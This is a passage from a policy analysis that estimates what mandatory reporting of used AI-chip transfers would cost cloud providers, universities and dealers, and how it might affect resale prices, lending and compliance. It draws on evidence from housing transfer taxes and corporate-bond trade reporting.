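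The three designs don't fit repossession well because they make the party giving up the chips file the report, and a borrower that has stopped paying may have no staff left to do it. A workable rule would make the lender file instead. According to Barkr, some loans already let the lender confirm remotely that the chips are running, so the lender may have a list of them. Recording all 2,000 serial numbers would cost about $1,170 if the machines were running, at 30 seconds a chip, or $35,000 if they were switched off and the lender had to read the labels, at 15 minutes a chip.

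Delay would cost the lender much more. At an average of $15,000 a chip, the fleet is worth $30 million, and holding it for an extra week would cost about $207,000, using the same financing cost and price decline as for dealers. Assuming one provider in 50 lost its chips this way each year, the cost would average about $4,100 per provider per year. Lenders would bear this cost first and might pass it on through higher interest rates. The totals below exclude it.

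Transfers between subsidiaries are common too, since a provider may put each data centre in a separate company. Moving 50 chips from one subsidiary to another changes the legal owner but not the ultimate parent. A report would cost only about $64, but the government would learn nothing new from an ownership check on a sister company.

Moving servers between two sites of the same company isn't a transfer, but it could still trigger a location rule. On a plain reading, the original text of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required a report when an owner moved a server from one foreign data centre to another.

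### Warranty exchanges

If warranty exchanges count as transfers, each one requires two reports, one from the provider for the failed chip it returns and one from the manufacturer for the replacement.

The best-known failure data come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. The yearly rate is:

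> 148 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 6.1 per cent

Adding the memory faults raises the annual fault rate from about 6 per cent to 9.1 per cent. Philpot derives the familiar 9 per cent figure from the 148 other faults alone, but the figure is correct only if the memory faults are included. A provider with 2,000 chips would have about 120 faults a year at the lower rate and 180 at the higher one.

These data are from 2024, and Meta has since had fewer faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 155 memory faults and 50 GPU computing faults in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. It gives the overall interruption rate but not the job's length. With eight GPUs per server, its figures imply that the job ran for about 74 days and that the yearly fault rate was 3.2 per cent, or 63 faults a year for the model provider.

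Interruptions do not always lead to replacements. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. A reset or reboot cleared many of its errors, and engineers replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory. However, Salpekar and colleagues credit part of Meta's improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs, some of which may have gone back to the manufacturer without ever interrupting a job.

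The model assumes 60 exchanges a year, with a range of 20 to 180. Exchanges would produce six times as many reports as the provider's ten sales, and twice as many at the low end of the range. Sales would produce about as many reports as exchanges only if the provider sold its old servers one at a time. Exchanges would still involve far fewer chips than sales, unless the supplier replaced whole boards. RDP, an Indian server vendor, mentions keeping complete SXM boards as spares. If each failure meant swapping an eight-chip board, 60 failures would change 480 serial numbers, almost as many as the provider sells.

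A provider that buys used chips would exchange fewer of them under warranty, because warranties tend to end at the first resale. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand V100s for a year and counted 50 recoverable incidents, mostly software failures. Without vendor support, the owner of such a cluster has to repair or replace chips at its own expense, and it would report a dead chip as scrapped instead of exchanged.

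Each exchange report would cost about $37, for half an hour of filing and two minutes to look up the serial number. Lost computing time could cost more. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU training run with hardware problems almost every week. When something failed, the team replaced the whole server with one of four spares. A provider without spares would lose the rent on all eight chips in the failed server. Suppose chips rent for $2 an hour on average and are busy 70 per cent of the time. If ownership checks delayed each of the year's 60 replacements by one day, the provider would lose about $16,000. A manufacturer could avoid these delays by checking the customer once, when it first sold the servers.

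### What universities already record

US universities buy much of their research equipment with federal grants, which come with property rules. According to CustomsMobile's *§ 200.313*, a copy of the main rule (2 CFR 200.313) as of June 2026, a university's records for each item must include a description, a serial number or other identifier, the funding source, who holds title, the cost, location and condition. When the university disposes of the item, it must add the date and sale price. It must also check the records against a physical inventory at least once every two years.

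This is close to a serial-level report, except that the list doesn't include the buyer's name or where the item went. The university also keeps these records itself, although the funding agency may ask for standard equipment reports.

Some universities apply the inventory more widely. The University of Minnesota counts all its capital equipment every two years and investigates differences between the count and its accounts. Large shared machines can have even better records. *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (2025) uses the history of Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's operators tracked each GPU's location, failures and removal by serial number. They moved about 16 per cent of the GPUs between nodes, so a registry that recorded locations more precisely than by building would need frequent updates.

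Cards that individual laboratories buy are harder to find. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service explains that grant rules treat an item as equipment only if it costs at least $10,000, or meets a lower threshold that the university uses in its own accounts. A used 80-gigabyte A100, at $7,000 to $9,500, could fall below the threshold, and a researcher might put one in a desktop computer without any central office knowing. A more expensive server has a property record, but the record may list only the server's serial number and nothing about the eight chips inside.

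The university would also have to work out which chips a rule covered. More than a third of Delta's GPUs are A40s, which Nvidia makes for graphics and lighter AI work. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster with 880 GPUs from four generations. The researchers had to leave out some of the GPUs because their monitoring tools didn't work reliably on them. Reading a serial number is simpler than measuring power use, but a single script may still not work on every machine.

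Large research universities usually have an export control office. It typically screens foreign partners, visitors and overseas shipments against restricted-party lists. Its staff could do the buyer checks for a verified report, but they would not normally see a domestic sale of surplus equipment.

### Surplus sales, donations and departing researchers

We assume that each year the model university makes four surplus sales, two donations, two transfers to universities that have hired its researchers, and two deliveries to a recycler.

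Surplus offices often sell by auction, where the buyer is unknown until the bidding ends. To file a verified report, the office would have to check every bidder in advance or hold the server until it had checked the winner.

A university may already have to wait before selling a valuable item bought with a grant. If the grant terms require it, the university must ask the agency what to do with the item, and it can sell one worth more than $10,000 if the agency doesn't answer within 120 days. Defense Department terms reproduced by CustomsMobile require the request for items worth more than $5,000. If prices fell by 2 per cent a month, a $165,000 server would lose about $13,000 in value over 120 days. A week of buyer checks wouldn't lengthen the wait if the surplus office found a buyer and finished the checks before it ended.

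The agency also gets a share of the proceeds. If a grant paid for 80 per cent of the server, the agency would be entitled to $132,000 of the $165,000. It may let the university keep $1,000 of that for selling expenses, which would cover the $210 of staff time for a verified report in the earlier example. A university that donates the chips may first have to settle the agency's share.

When a researcher moves to another university, the equipment may follow. The old university might transfer title or only lend the machine, and a rule that counted changes of holder would cover both. The new university is easy to identify, but a laboratory may arrange the move without telling the property office. The researcher could carry a single card in their luggage, and if it cost too little to be listed in the property records, the next inventory wouldn't show it was missing.

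### What each owner would pay

Both owners have the same first-year fixed costs as the broker: $1,000 for batch notices, $5,000 for serial-level reports and $10,000 for verified reports. As before, these costs range from half to double these amounts, and fall by 80 per cent after the first year. Staff time costs $70 an hour and a working chip is worth $15,000. The table gives the remaining assumptions, with low and high values in brackets.

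| Assumption | Cloud provider | University |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving each year | 500, all sold | 40, of which 8 scrapped |
| Asking departments about transfers | – | 10 hours a year (0–30) |
| Preparing a quarterly batch notice | 1 hour (30 minutes–4 hours) | 1 hour (30 minutes–4 hours) |
| Filing any other report | 30 minutes (3 minutes–1 hour) | 1 hour (30 minutes–2 hours) |
| Serial number of a working chip | 30 seconds (0–2 minutes) | 2 minutes (30 seconds–5 minutes) |
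| Serial number of a scrapped chip | – | 15 minutes (2–30 minutes) |
| Check on a recipient | 2¼ hours if new, 15 minutes if not (15 minutes–4 hours) | Same |
| Sales that checks delay by a week | 2 of 10 (0–5) | 1 of 4 (0–4) |

Half the recipients are new. The university takes longer to file because its transfers vary more and its staff get less practice. FinCEN's figures suggested that an inexperienced filer needs nearly twice as long. The ten hours cover contacting 15 departments every quarter, for ten minutes each.

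| | First year: central (low–high) | Later year: central (low–high) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, batch notice | $1,300 ($600–3,100) | $500 ($200–1,500) |
| Cloud provider, serial-level report | $5,600 ($2,500–11,900) | $1,600 ($500–3,900) |
| Cloud provider, verified report | $21,900 ($5,200–50,600) | $13,900 ($1,200–34,600) |
| University, batch notice | $2,000 ($600–5,200) | $1,200 ($200–3,600) |
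| University, serial-level report | $6,600 ($2,900–14,000) | $2,600 ($900–6,000) |
| University, verified report | $12,900 ($5,600–28,400) | $4,900 ($1,600–12,400) |

These totals exclude warranty exchanges. Counting them would raise the provider's cost in later years for serial-level reports from $1,600 to $3,900, or to $16,900 at the high estimate. The cost for verified reports would rise from $13,900 to $17,200, assuming each exchange requires a 15-minute check on the manufacturer. A batch notice would need only an extra line or two.

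If the law also required an initial inventory, the university would pay more than the provider. Finding 300 chips at 15 minutes each would cost $5,250, nearly as much as its first year of serial-level reporting. The provider could list all 2,000 of its chips for about $1,170.

Delays account for about three quarters of the provider's later-year cost for verified reports. The provider could avoid much of the delay cost by renting out the old servers until the buyer's papers arrived, as long as it didn't need the space and power for their replacements. Without delays, the later-year cost would fall to about $3,500.

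These costs would be small for the provider. At the rental income assumed above, it earns about $24.5 million a year. If we also assume that 40 per cent of that is gross margin, verified reports would cost about 0.14 per cent of the margin in a later year, compared with 3.7 per cent for the broker. The university has no comparable margin, but serial-level reports would take 23 hours of staff time a year and verified reports about 36.

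### Why the university pays more per chip

The next table shows the central cost, both per chip and as a share of the value of the working chips transferred. The figure before each slash is for the first year, and the figure after it is for a later year.

| | Cost per chip | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider, batch notice | $2.56 / $0.96 | 0.02% / 0.006% |
| Cloud provider, serial-level report | $11.28 / $3.28 | 0.08% / 0.02% |
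| Cloud provider, verified report | $44 / $28 | 0.29% / 0.19% |
| University, batch notice | $50 / $30 | 0.41% / 0.25% |
| University, serial-level report | $165 / $65 | 1.4% / 0.5% |
| University, verified report | $323 / $123 | 2.7% / 1.0% |

In a later year of serial-level reporting, the university pays about nine times as much per chip as the broker and 20 times as much as the cloud provider. The cost per chip breaks down as follows:

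| Serial-level report, later year | University | Broker | Disposition firm | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $25.00 | $0.67 | $0.60 | $2.00 |
| Asking departments | $17.50 | – | – | – |
| Filing | $17.50 | $4.67 | $1.40 | $0.70 |
| Serial numbers | $5.37 | $2.33 | $2.28 | $0.58 |
| Total | $65.37 | $7.67 | $4.28 | $3.28 |

The university spreads its fixed cost over only 40 chips and files a separate report for every four. The cloud provider also sells rarely, but it pays less per chip than the broker because it sells 50 chips at a time. Selling rarely is therefore expensive only if the sales are also small. A university could lower its cost by sending retired chips to one surplus office and selling them together once a year, although some would lose value before the sale.

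The comparison is less reliable for the university than for the provider. The university's fixed cost is an assumption taken from the broker's case, and nobody seems to have published how many AI chips universities transfer each year or how many of those are single cards.

### What reporting costs a buyer

Neither owner files a report when it buys chips, but each has to prove its identity if reports are verified. The cloud provider buys 500 chips a year to replace the ones it sells. If its investors include several funds, gathering the ownership documents might take four hours the first time and 15 minutes for each later purchase. With ten purchases, this paperwork would cost about $440 in the first year.

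Delay matters more here too. If checks held up two purchases of 50 chips for a week each, the provider would lose about $23,500 in rent before electricity. Paying later would save it roughly $3,500 in financing, leaving a loss of about $20,000, which is more than its whole cost as a seller in a later year. Some of the rent is only postponed, since a chip put into use a week late may also be taken out of use a week late, but it will probably earn less by then.

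A form designed for companies may not suit a university, which has no shareholders. Researchers who order their own laboratory's server may not know who can sign for the university. A week's wait could be serious if the grant paying for the server was about to expire.

Sellers might also prefer customers who have their paperwork ready. Checking a new buyer costs $158 in staff time, or about $20 a chip for one eight-chip server. For a familiar customer buying 400 chips, a 15-minute check costs about four cents a chip. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security sought better vetting and reporting for chip factories' newer customers, which gave the factories a similar reason to favour established ones.

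Sellers might lose few sales if they stopped dealing with small cloud providers. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 GPU cloud providers, rated 84 of them and put their coverage at 95 per cent of the market by volume. If that share refers to the rated providers, the other 125 account for only about 5 per cent.

Most sellers would probably add a surcharge rather than turn a customer away. In the earlier example, the verified report on a $165,000 server cost $1,350, including a week's delay, so a surcharge of 1 per cent would cover it. A small provider could afford that. In a shortage, though, a seller with several offers at the same price has little reason to wait a week for a buyer's documents, so a new provider might have to pay a deposit or have its documents ready before making an offer.

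## Would reporting reduce trade in used chips or lower their price?

A reporting duty would add a small cost to each sale of a used chip, as a tax would. Some owners would decide that selling was no longer worth it. In the remaining sales, the buyer would pay more, the seller would keep less, or both. Any estimate has to cover both the number of sales and the price, because the same cost affects both.

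### How buyers and sellers would share the cost

The side with better alternatives to the sale pays less of the cost of reporting. A cloud provider that could rent computing or buy new chips instead won't pay much extra for a used server. If the owner has no other use for the server, the owner will pay most of the cost to make the sale.

Economists describe this with two elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which owners then offer more for sale. For a small cost:

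> Seller's share of the cost = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)
>
> Percentage fall in sales = cost as a percentage of the price × supply elasticity × seller's share

How buyers and sellers split the cost of reporting does not depend on who files the report, but the invoice price does. If the law made the buyer file, the buyer would offer less. A seller who files will try to recover part of the cost by asking for more, so quoted prices could rise slightly even though sellers kept less.

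There are no good estimates of these elasticities for used AI chips, so the example below uses assumed values. In a weak market, where buyers have plenty of other offers, demand has an elasticity of 3 and supply has an elasticity of 1. In a strong market, where owners can easily keep their servers busy, demand has an elasticity of 1 and supply has an elasticity of 3. The chip sells for $25,000.

| | Cost per chip | Share of price | Seller's loss, weak demand | Seller's loss, strong demand |
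|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch notice | $1 | 0.004% | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Serial-level report | $8 | 0.03% | $6 | $2 |
| Verified report, no delay | $26 | 0.1% | $20 | $7 |
| Verified report, one-week delay | $200 | 0.8% | $150 | $50 |

The first two costs are what the model broker pays per chip. The verified costs are for a chip in an eight-chip server and leave out fixed costs. With a week's delay, the buyer pays $25,050 and the seller keeps $24,850 after costs when demand is weak. When demand is strong, the buyer pays $25,150 and the seller keeps $24,950. Sales fall by 0.6 per cent in both markets.

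That covers only the higher cost per sale. The market could also shrink if small dealers stop selling AI chips, or if chips lose value while the seller waits for a buyer's documents.

### What taxes on house sales did to trade

Housing offers a check on the assumed elasticities, because governments have added costs of a similar size to house sales. In February 2008 Toronto began charging home buyers a land transfer tax that averaged 1.1 per cent of the price. The suburbs just across the city boundary had no such city tax. *The effects of land transfer taxes on real estate markets* (Dachis, Duranton and Turner, 2011) compares sales of single-family homes within three kilometres of the boundary, before and after the change. Its preferred estimate is that the tax reduced sales by 14 per cent, with a likely range of 10 to 20 per cent. Prices fell by about the amount of the tax, so sellers seem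 to have borne nearly all of it, although a price change of 1 per cent is hard to measure precisely.

Buyers also hurried to avoid the tax. Sales in Toronto ran about 20 per cent higher in the last two months of 2007, and Dachis and colleagues adjusted for this rush. Chip owners might similarly sell early to avoid a reporting duty, which would make the drop afterwards look larger than it was.

The effect in Toronto lasted. *To Own or to Rent?* (Han, Ngai and Sheedy, 2024) followed the same market until 2012 and found that homeowners became about 12 per cent less likely to list their home in any given month and stayed 14 months longer on average. Homes also took longer to sell, and prices fell by 1.49 per cent, slightly more than the 1.33 percentage points the study estimates the tax added.

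Britain did the reverse from September 2008 until the end of 2009, when it suspended a 1 per cent tax on homes sold for between £125,000 and £175,000. In *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes*, Best and Kleven (2018) used records of every UK property sale and found that activity in this price range rose by 20 per cent. Their summary for general readers, *The surprising power of tax stimulus to the housing market*, adds that about 30 per cent of the gain disappeared over the following year, because some buyers had only brought their purchases forward.

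In *The Incidence of Transaction Taxes*, Besley, Meads and Surico (2014) studied the same tax holiday and found that transactions rose by only about 8 per cent, and most of that rise soon reversed. They estimated that British buyers gained about £900 of an average tax cut of £1,500, or around 60 per cent. Buyers in Toronto, by contrast, bore almost none of the cost of the tax there. The split varies between markets, so the chip example should cover both cases.

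In Toronto, sales fell by about 13 per cent for each 1 per cent of the price charged in tax. At that rate, a verified report costing 0.8 per cent of the price would reduce sales of used chips by about 10 per cent, far more than the 0.6 per cent in the example. Dachis and colleagues also suggest comparing the fall in sales with the rise in the total cost of a transaction. Buying a home in Toronto already cost 6 to 7 per cent of the price in fees, taxes and moving expenses. The new tax raised that total by about 15 per cent, so each 1 per cent increase in the cost of a transaction meant about 1 per cent fewer sales. If we assume that trading a used server already costs 10 per cent of its price in commission, testing and transport, the verified report would add 8 per cent to that cost and reduce sales by about 8 per cent.

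Both figures are probably too high for chips. A family can often stay in a slightly unsuitable house for years, so a modest tax deters many moves. A cloud company replacing its H100s usually needs their power and rack space for the new machines, which makes keeping the old ones expensive. The Toronto figures would be more believable in a shortage, when an owner could keep renting out an old server instead of selling it.

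A reporting duty might also lead some small users to rent computing instead of buying used chips. In the housing market, Han and colleagues found that purchases by people who meant to live in the home fell by 9.6 per cent, while purchases by investors who meant to let it rose by 9.3 per cent, even though both groups paid the tax. Families pay the tax again every time they move, whereas a landlord can change tenants without buying another house. Similarly, a company that keeps its servers for years and rents out computing would file few reports.

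Reporting would be most likely to deter the cheapest sales. Suppose a university sells a single A100 to a new buyer for $8,000. A verified report takes about $195 of staff time, or 2.4 per cent of the price, not counting the cost of any delay. If the university sold eight A100s together, the report would cost about 0.3 per cent of the total price. Sellers would therefore have a reason to combine small sales, so the number of sales could fall more than the number of chips sold.

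### What happened when bond dealers had to report

Like used servers, US corporate bonds trade mostly through dealers, without a central exchange. Since July 2002, dealers have had to report every trade in eligible bonds to the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE). At first the regulator published the reports for only some of these bonds, and it added the rest in stages until 2005.

*The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) and most other studies compare bonds whose trades the regulator published with bonds whose trades it kept confidential. Dealers had to report trades in both groups, so these studies measure the effect of publishing prices, not of reporting them. A chip registry might publish nothing. None of the three designs collects prices, so a government that used any of them would have no prices to publish.

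Publishing bond prices mostly helped customers, who could bargain better when they saw recent prices. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2006), in *Transparency and Liquidity*, ran an experiment with 90 matched pairs of bonds, choosing one of each pair at random to have its prices published from April 2003. They measured the spread, the gap between what dealers pay for a bond and what they charge for it. For trades of 101 to 250 bonds, the spread fell by 22 or 38 cents more per $100 on the bonds with published prices than on the others, depending on the method. Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007), in *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, also found that trading costs dropped when publication began.

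Trading volume did not increase in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, even though trading became cheaper. The experiment also included 30 bonds that traded less than once every two days, and it found no significant change in their spreads after their prices were published. A particular configuration of used server probably trades more like those 30 bonds than like the active ones.

The effect on trading in other bonds is disputed. Asquith and colleagues found that publication reduced the number of trades by 11.7 per cent overall and by 71.1 per cent among the last bonds to join, which were mostly riskier and less actively traded. The dollar volume didn't change significantly, because small trades disappeared while the average trade grew. *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market-Making* (Lewis and Schwert, 2021) found that volume rose. It used a stricter comparison, between bonds of similar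 size and current credit rating that the same dealer was trading at the same time. Dealers' profits still fell by about 24 per cent.

Dealers earn less when customers can check prices, so some may stop holding stock. *Rethinking Transparency* (Meli, Todorova and Diaz, 2024), a paper from Barclays, which is a bond dealer with an interest in the question, found that publishing bond prices raised trading costs in Europe. In the paper's model, this happens when holding stock is expensive and dealers have little to fear from better-informed customers. Dealers then arrange more trades between customers instead of buying the bonds themselves. Used servers are certainly expensive to hold while their prices are falling. If a government published chip prices, some asset disposition firms might sell servers on the owner's behalf instead of buying them outright, and the owner would wait longer for the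 money.

Bonds whose prices stayed unpublished are the closest comparison here to a confidential registry. *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2005) compares large investors' trades before and after TRACE began. Trading costs fell by about 50 per cent for bonds whose prices TRACE published and by 20 per cent for the others. The paper attributes the second fall to a spillover, since published prices also help investors value similar bonds.

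Confidential reporting probably didn't make bond trading much more expensive, because costs for the unpublished bonds would have risen if it had. That is mildly reassuring for chip sellers, but the spillover could have hidden a small increase. Bond dealers were also regulated financial firms that handled many trades, whereas a broker or university might have to fill in each chip report by hand.

### When small dealers leave

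Bond dealers warned that TRACE would heavily burden small firms. But Bessembinder and colleagues found that the large dealers lost market share after it began, which suggests that reporting did not push business towards the biggest firms. A later review (abstract in FINRA's *TRACE Independent Academic Studies*) found that dealers cut jobs and pay, and moved some trading into loans and credit derivatives. Both changes could have happened because published prices reduced dealers' profits, so neither is good evidence about the cost of filing.

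First-year fixed costs could also drive out small chip dealers, since they could take much of the commission of a dealer that sells only a couple of AI servers a year. If such dealers handle 5 per cent of all sales, half of them leave under verified reporting, and a third of their customers never find another dealer, trade would fall by about 0.8 per cent. If serial-level reporting drove out a quarter of these dealers, the fall would be about 0.4 per cent. These shares are all assumptions, and the 5 per cent could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

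Owners who relied on those dealers could lose much more than the average seller. If a university's usual dealer stopped buying and the next best offer for a $200,000 server was 5 per cent lower, the university would lose $10,000, about 50 times the staff cost of a verified report. An owner with hundreds of servers would lose little, because large firms would still bid for them.

### When prices fall during the wait

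The $200 cost of a verified report with a week's delay is based on used prices falling by 2 per cent a month. If prices held steady, the cost would be about $84 a chip. If they fell by 5 per cent a month, it would be about $370.

When demand is weak, prices tend to fall faster, so the wait costs more, and the seller also has to bear more of that cost. The seller loses about $280 a chip if prices fall by 5 per cent a month and the seller bears three quarters of the cost, compared with about $21 if prices are steady and the seller bears a quarter.

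A buyer might also withdraw after ten days of checks, leaving the seller to find another buyer after market conditions have changed. Sellers could reduce this risk by favouring buyers they have already checked, but they would then get fewer offers for each server.

### Could ownership records raise prices?

So far reporting has been only a cost. It could also make used chips more valuable if the records reassured buyers.

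The economist George Akerlof made the argument in 1970 using the example of second-hand cars, calling the bad ones "lemons". Suppose half of all used servers are sound and worth $200,000 to a buyer, and the other half are worth $100,000 because of hidden problems. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $150,000. An owner who knows that a server is sound, and could earn $170,000 by keeping it, won't sell at that price. Once those owners withdraw, buyers realise that only the bad servers are left, and the price falls to $100,000. The sound servers go unsold, even though buyers who knew they were sound would pay more than the $170,000 their owners want.

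A trustworthy record can prevent this by letting the owner of a sound server prove its condition. Car buyers order vehicle history reports, which typically list accidents, mileage and changes of title, for much the same reason. People pay for these reports, which suggests that the information is useful, but we can't infer from this how much a good report adds to a car's price.

A chip transfer report would cover little of what a car report does. It would show who had owned a server and when, but not how hot it had run or how often it had failed. Used-chip buyers already pay considerably more for refurbished machines, which suggests that they worry about condition. Ownership records would help them judge it only indirectly. For example, several owners in two years might be a warning sign.

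The records would be more useful for proving a chip's origin. A buyer may worry that a server is stolen, that a lender still has a claim on it, or that an earlier owner broke export rules. Suppose a buyer would lose the whole $25,000 if a chip had one of these problems, and a registry check would rule them out. If one chip in 1,000 had a problem, the check would be worth $25, about three times the cost of a serial-level report. At one in 100, it would be worth $250, more than the cost of a verified report with a week's delay. A serial-level report would pay for itself if the risk were above about one in 3,100. The actual rate is unknown, and it is probably very low for servers that come directly from a large cloud company.

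Buyers would get this benefit only if they could use the registry. If it were confidential, the government might know that a server was stolen when the buyer didn't. The government could let buyers enter a serial number and learn only whether the seller was the last recorded owner. This check wouldn't work with batch notices, because they have no serial numbers.

Records would also start out incomplete. An honest owner who bought H100s in 2023 would have no earlier reports to show, and buyers might treat those chips with the same suspicion as stolen ones. In the first few years, some sellers could therefore get a lower price than sellers whose chips had better records.

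Bond markets provide some evidence that information can lower costs for the original issuers as well as for traders. *Secondary Market Transparency and Corporate Bond Issuing Costs* used the staged start of TRACE publication and found that companies could issue bonds more cheaply once trading in them was public. The savings went mainly to smaller, lower-rated bonds, and the main reason seems to have been that investors were more equally informed when the bonds were first sold. The bond issuers benefited from published prices, though, and a confidential list of chip owners would give investors in small cloud providers much less information.

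### What would change for lenders?

If verified reports lowered the forced-sale price of a $25,000 chip by $200, a lender that normally advanced 80 per cent of a chip's value might lend $160 less. This would matter most to a borrower already close to its borrowing limit.

Better records could offset that loss. A lender could check that a borrower held the chips it offered as collateral and hadn't pledged them to anyone else. American lenders already file public notices of their claims, but a notice may cover "all equipment" without listing serial numbers.

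Suppose a provider borrows $20,000 against each chip and repays the loan evenly over four years, so its average balance is $10,000. If better records led the lender to cut the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the provider would save $100 per chip over the four years. A cut of 0.02 points would cover the $8 cost of a serial-level report. But lenders would need access to the registry, and they might keep some of the saving.

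Lenders also have bigger worries than ownership. Barkr quotes the head of one lending firm, Tacora Capital, who has struggled to work out how quickly GPUs lose value, and a bank chief executive who doubts that anyone knows how long they stay useful. Neither could learn this from ownership records. Barkr also finds that an H100 server running in a data centre with a secure power supply is better collateral than the same server in a warehouse. A serial-level report would give the address, which might help a lender tell the two apart, but it wouldn't show whether the server was switched on.

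### How large would the effect be?

In the ranges below, the low figures for trade come from the assumed elasticities. The high figures use the Toronto result of 13 per cent fewer sales for each 1 per cent of cost, plus the assumed loss from small dealers leaving. The seller bears a quarter of the cost at the low end and all of it at the high end.

| | Fall in the number of sales | Seller's loss on a $25,000 chip |
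|---|---|---|
| Batch notice | Less than 0.1% | $1 or less |
| Serial-level report | Less than 1% | $2–8 |
| Verified report, few delays | 0.2–3% | $12–50 |
| Verified report, every sale delayed by a week | 0.6–11% | $50–200 |

The third row uses an average cost of 0.2 per cent of the price, which is roughly what the model broker and disposition firm would pay if only some sales had problems. The lower half of each range is more likely as long as most sellers are clearing space for new machines. The ranges don't include any gain from better records, and for serial-level reports even a small gain could offset the whole loss.

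Ordinary price changes are much larger than this. Barkr's resale index rose by 7.65 per cent in March 2026, which would add about $1,900 to the price of a $25,000 chip. Prices can also fall quickly. Kshirsagar, writing for Princeton CITP, notes that used Teslas lost 25 to 30 per cent of their value in the year after the company cut its new-car prices, and argues that each new generation of chips pushes down the price of older ones in a similar way. At that rate, a $25,000 chip would lose more than $200 in two weeks.

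Even if verifying reports delayed every sale, the effect would be hard to detect in price data. Suppose monthly prices typically vary by 3 per cent around a stable average. This assumption makes detection easier than it would be in practice, because the market's average price keeps moving. Simply comparing prices before and after reporting began would require more than nine years of data for each period to detect a change of 0.8 per cent. An experiment like the one with matched bonds would need much less time, because market-wide price changes would affect both groups equally.

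A fall in trade could go unnoticed too, because nobody has a sound count of current sales. A registry would eventually provide a much better count, but only of sales made once reporting began. Asquith and colleagues had the same problem with bonds. There were no systematic records of trading before TRACE, so they couldn't apply their main method to the first bonds whose trades the regulator published.

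The effect would be easier to see if checks took a month, or where the cost per chip is highest, such as in sales of single cards or small university lots. On the earlier assumptions, a 30-day wait would cost about 3 per cent of the price, which would remove more than a third of sales at the rate found in the Toronto study. Sellers would certainly notice the drop, but the exact figure is unreliable because a cost that large is well outside the range the study measured.

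## Would reporting push sales into unreported channels?

Most dealers, cloud providers and universities would probably file their reports, because they routinely follow the law. Some lawful sellers would not, because they had never heard of the requirement or thought it too much trouble for one server. Smugglers already hide their sales from export officials and would hide them from a registry too.

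For sellers who file, the duty mainly adds the costs estimated above, but once they have named the buyer in a report, they would also find it harder to claim ignorance later. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, argue that export law encourages companies to learn as little as possible about who ends up with their chips, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

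Reporting would push a sale into unreported channels only if the buyer or seller chose a different trading partner to avoid the report. A laboratory that didn't know about the reporting duty would leave its sale out of the records, but it would still sell to the same buyer as before. Smugglers would have a good reason to switch partners, because an honest dealer would report selling to them.

### When would a seller skip a report?

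In the simplest economic model, a seller is tempted to skip a report when:

> Cost of the report > chance of detection × penalty

The table shows the probability of detection needed to remove the temptation to avoid reporting, using the earlier costs for a $165,000 server and three assumed penalties.

| | Cost | $1,000 penalty | $10,000 penalty | $100,000 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch notice | $35 | 3.5% | 0.35% | 0.04% |
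| Serial-level report | $54 | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Verified report, no delay | $210 | 21% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Verified report, one-week delay | $1,350 | Over 100% | 13.5% | 1.4% |

Even if the government caught every offender, a $1,000 penalty for not reporting would cost less than a verified report that delayed the sale by a week.

The table leaves out fixed costs, which matter a lot to sellers with few sales. A dealer that sold one AI server a year could save about $5,050 in the first year by ignoring serial-level reporting. With a $10,000 penalty, the chance of detection would have to be about 50 per cent to deter it, instead of 0.5 per cent. The dealer could also stop selling AI servers, but if it continues, it has more reason to cheat than a broker with 200 sales.

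Whether officials detect an unreported sale would depend partly on what happens to the server next. Suppose a cloud company sells a server to a university without reporting the sale, and the university later reports selling it to someone else. If reports included serial numbers, officials would notice that the university had sold a server still recorded as the cloud company's, but they could not tell this from batch notices.

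If half of all buyers eventually resold their servers and filed reports, and officials followed up one mismatch in five, the cloud company would have a 10 per cent chance of being caught. With a $10,000 penalty, the expected fine would be $1,000, which is more than a serial-level report costs but less than a verified report with a week's delay. Both shares are assumptions, and one in five may be optimistic. According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, and one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

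### Why buyers might insist on a report

A seller who wants to skip the report needs a buyer who will accept an unreported sale. Many buyers would object if a missing report could leave them without a warranty or a loan, or lower the resale price.

The model cloud provider exchanges about 3 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, a year's warranty cover on a $165,000 server is worth roughly $5,000. If the manufacturer accepted claims only from the recorded owner, the buyer in an unreported sale would lose that cover, which is worth five times the seller's expected fine.

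The effect on a loan could matter even more. Suppose a lender would normally advance 80 per cent of the price, or $132,000, but refuses servers with gaps in their records. If the buyer had to borrow elsewhere at a rate five percentage points higher, the extra interest would be up to $6,600 in the first year. If the server would otherwise resell later for $80,000, a 5 per cent discount for the missing report would cost the buyer another $4,000.

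A buyer facing any of these losses would demand a report or a lower price. A discount of only 0.8 per cent would cancel what the seller saved by avoiding a verified report and its week's delay. If the seller had skipped a serial-level report, a discount of 0.03 per cent would be enough.

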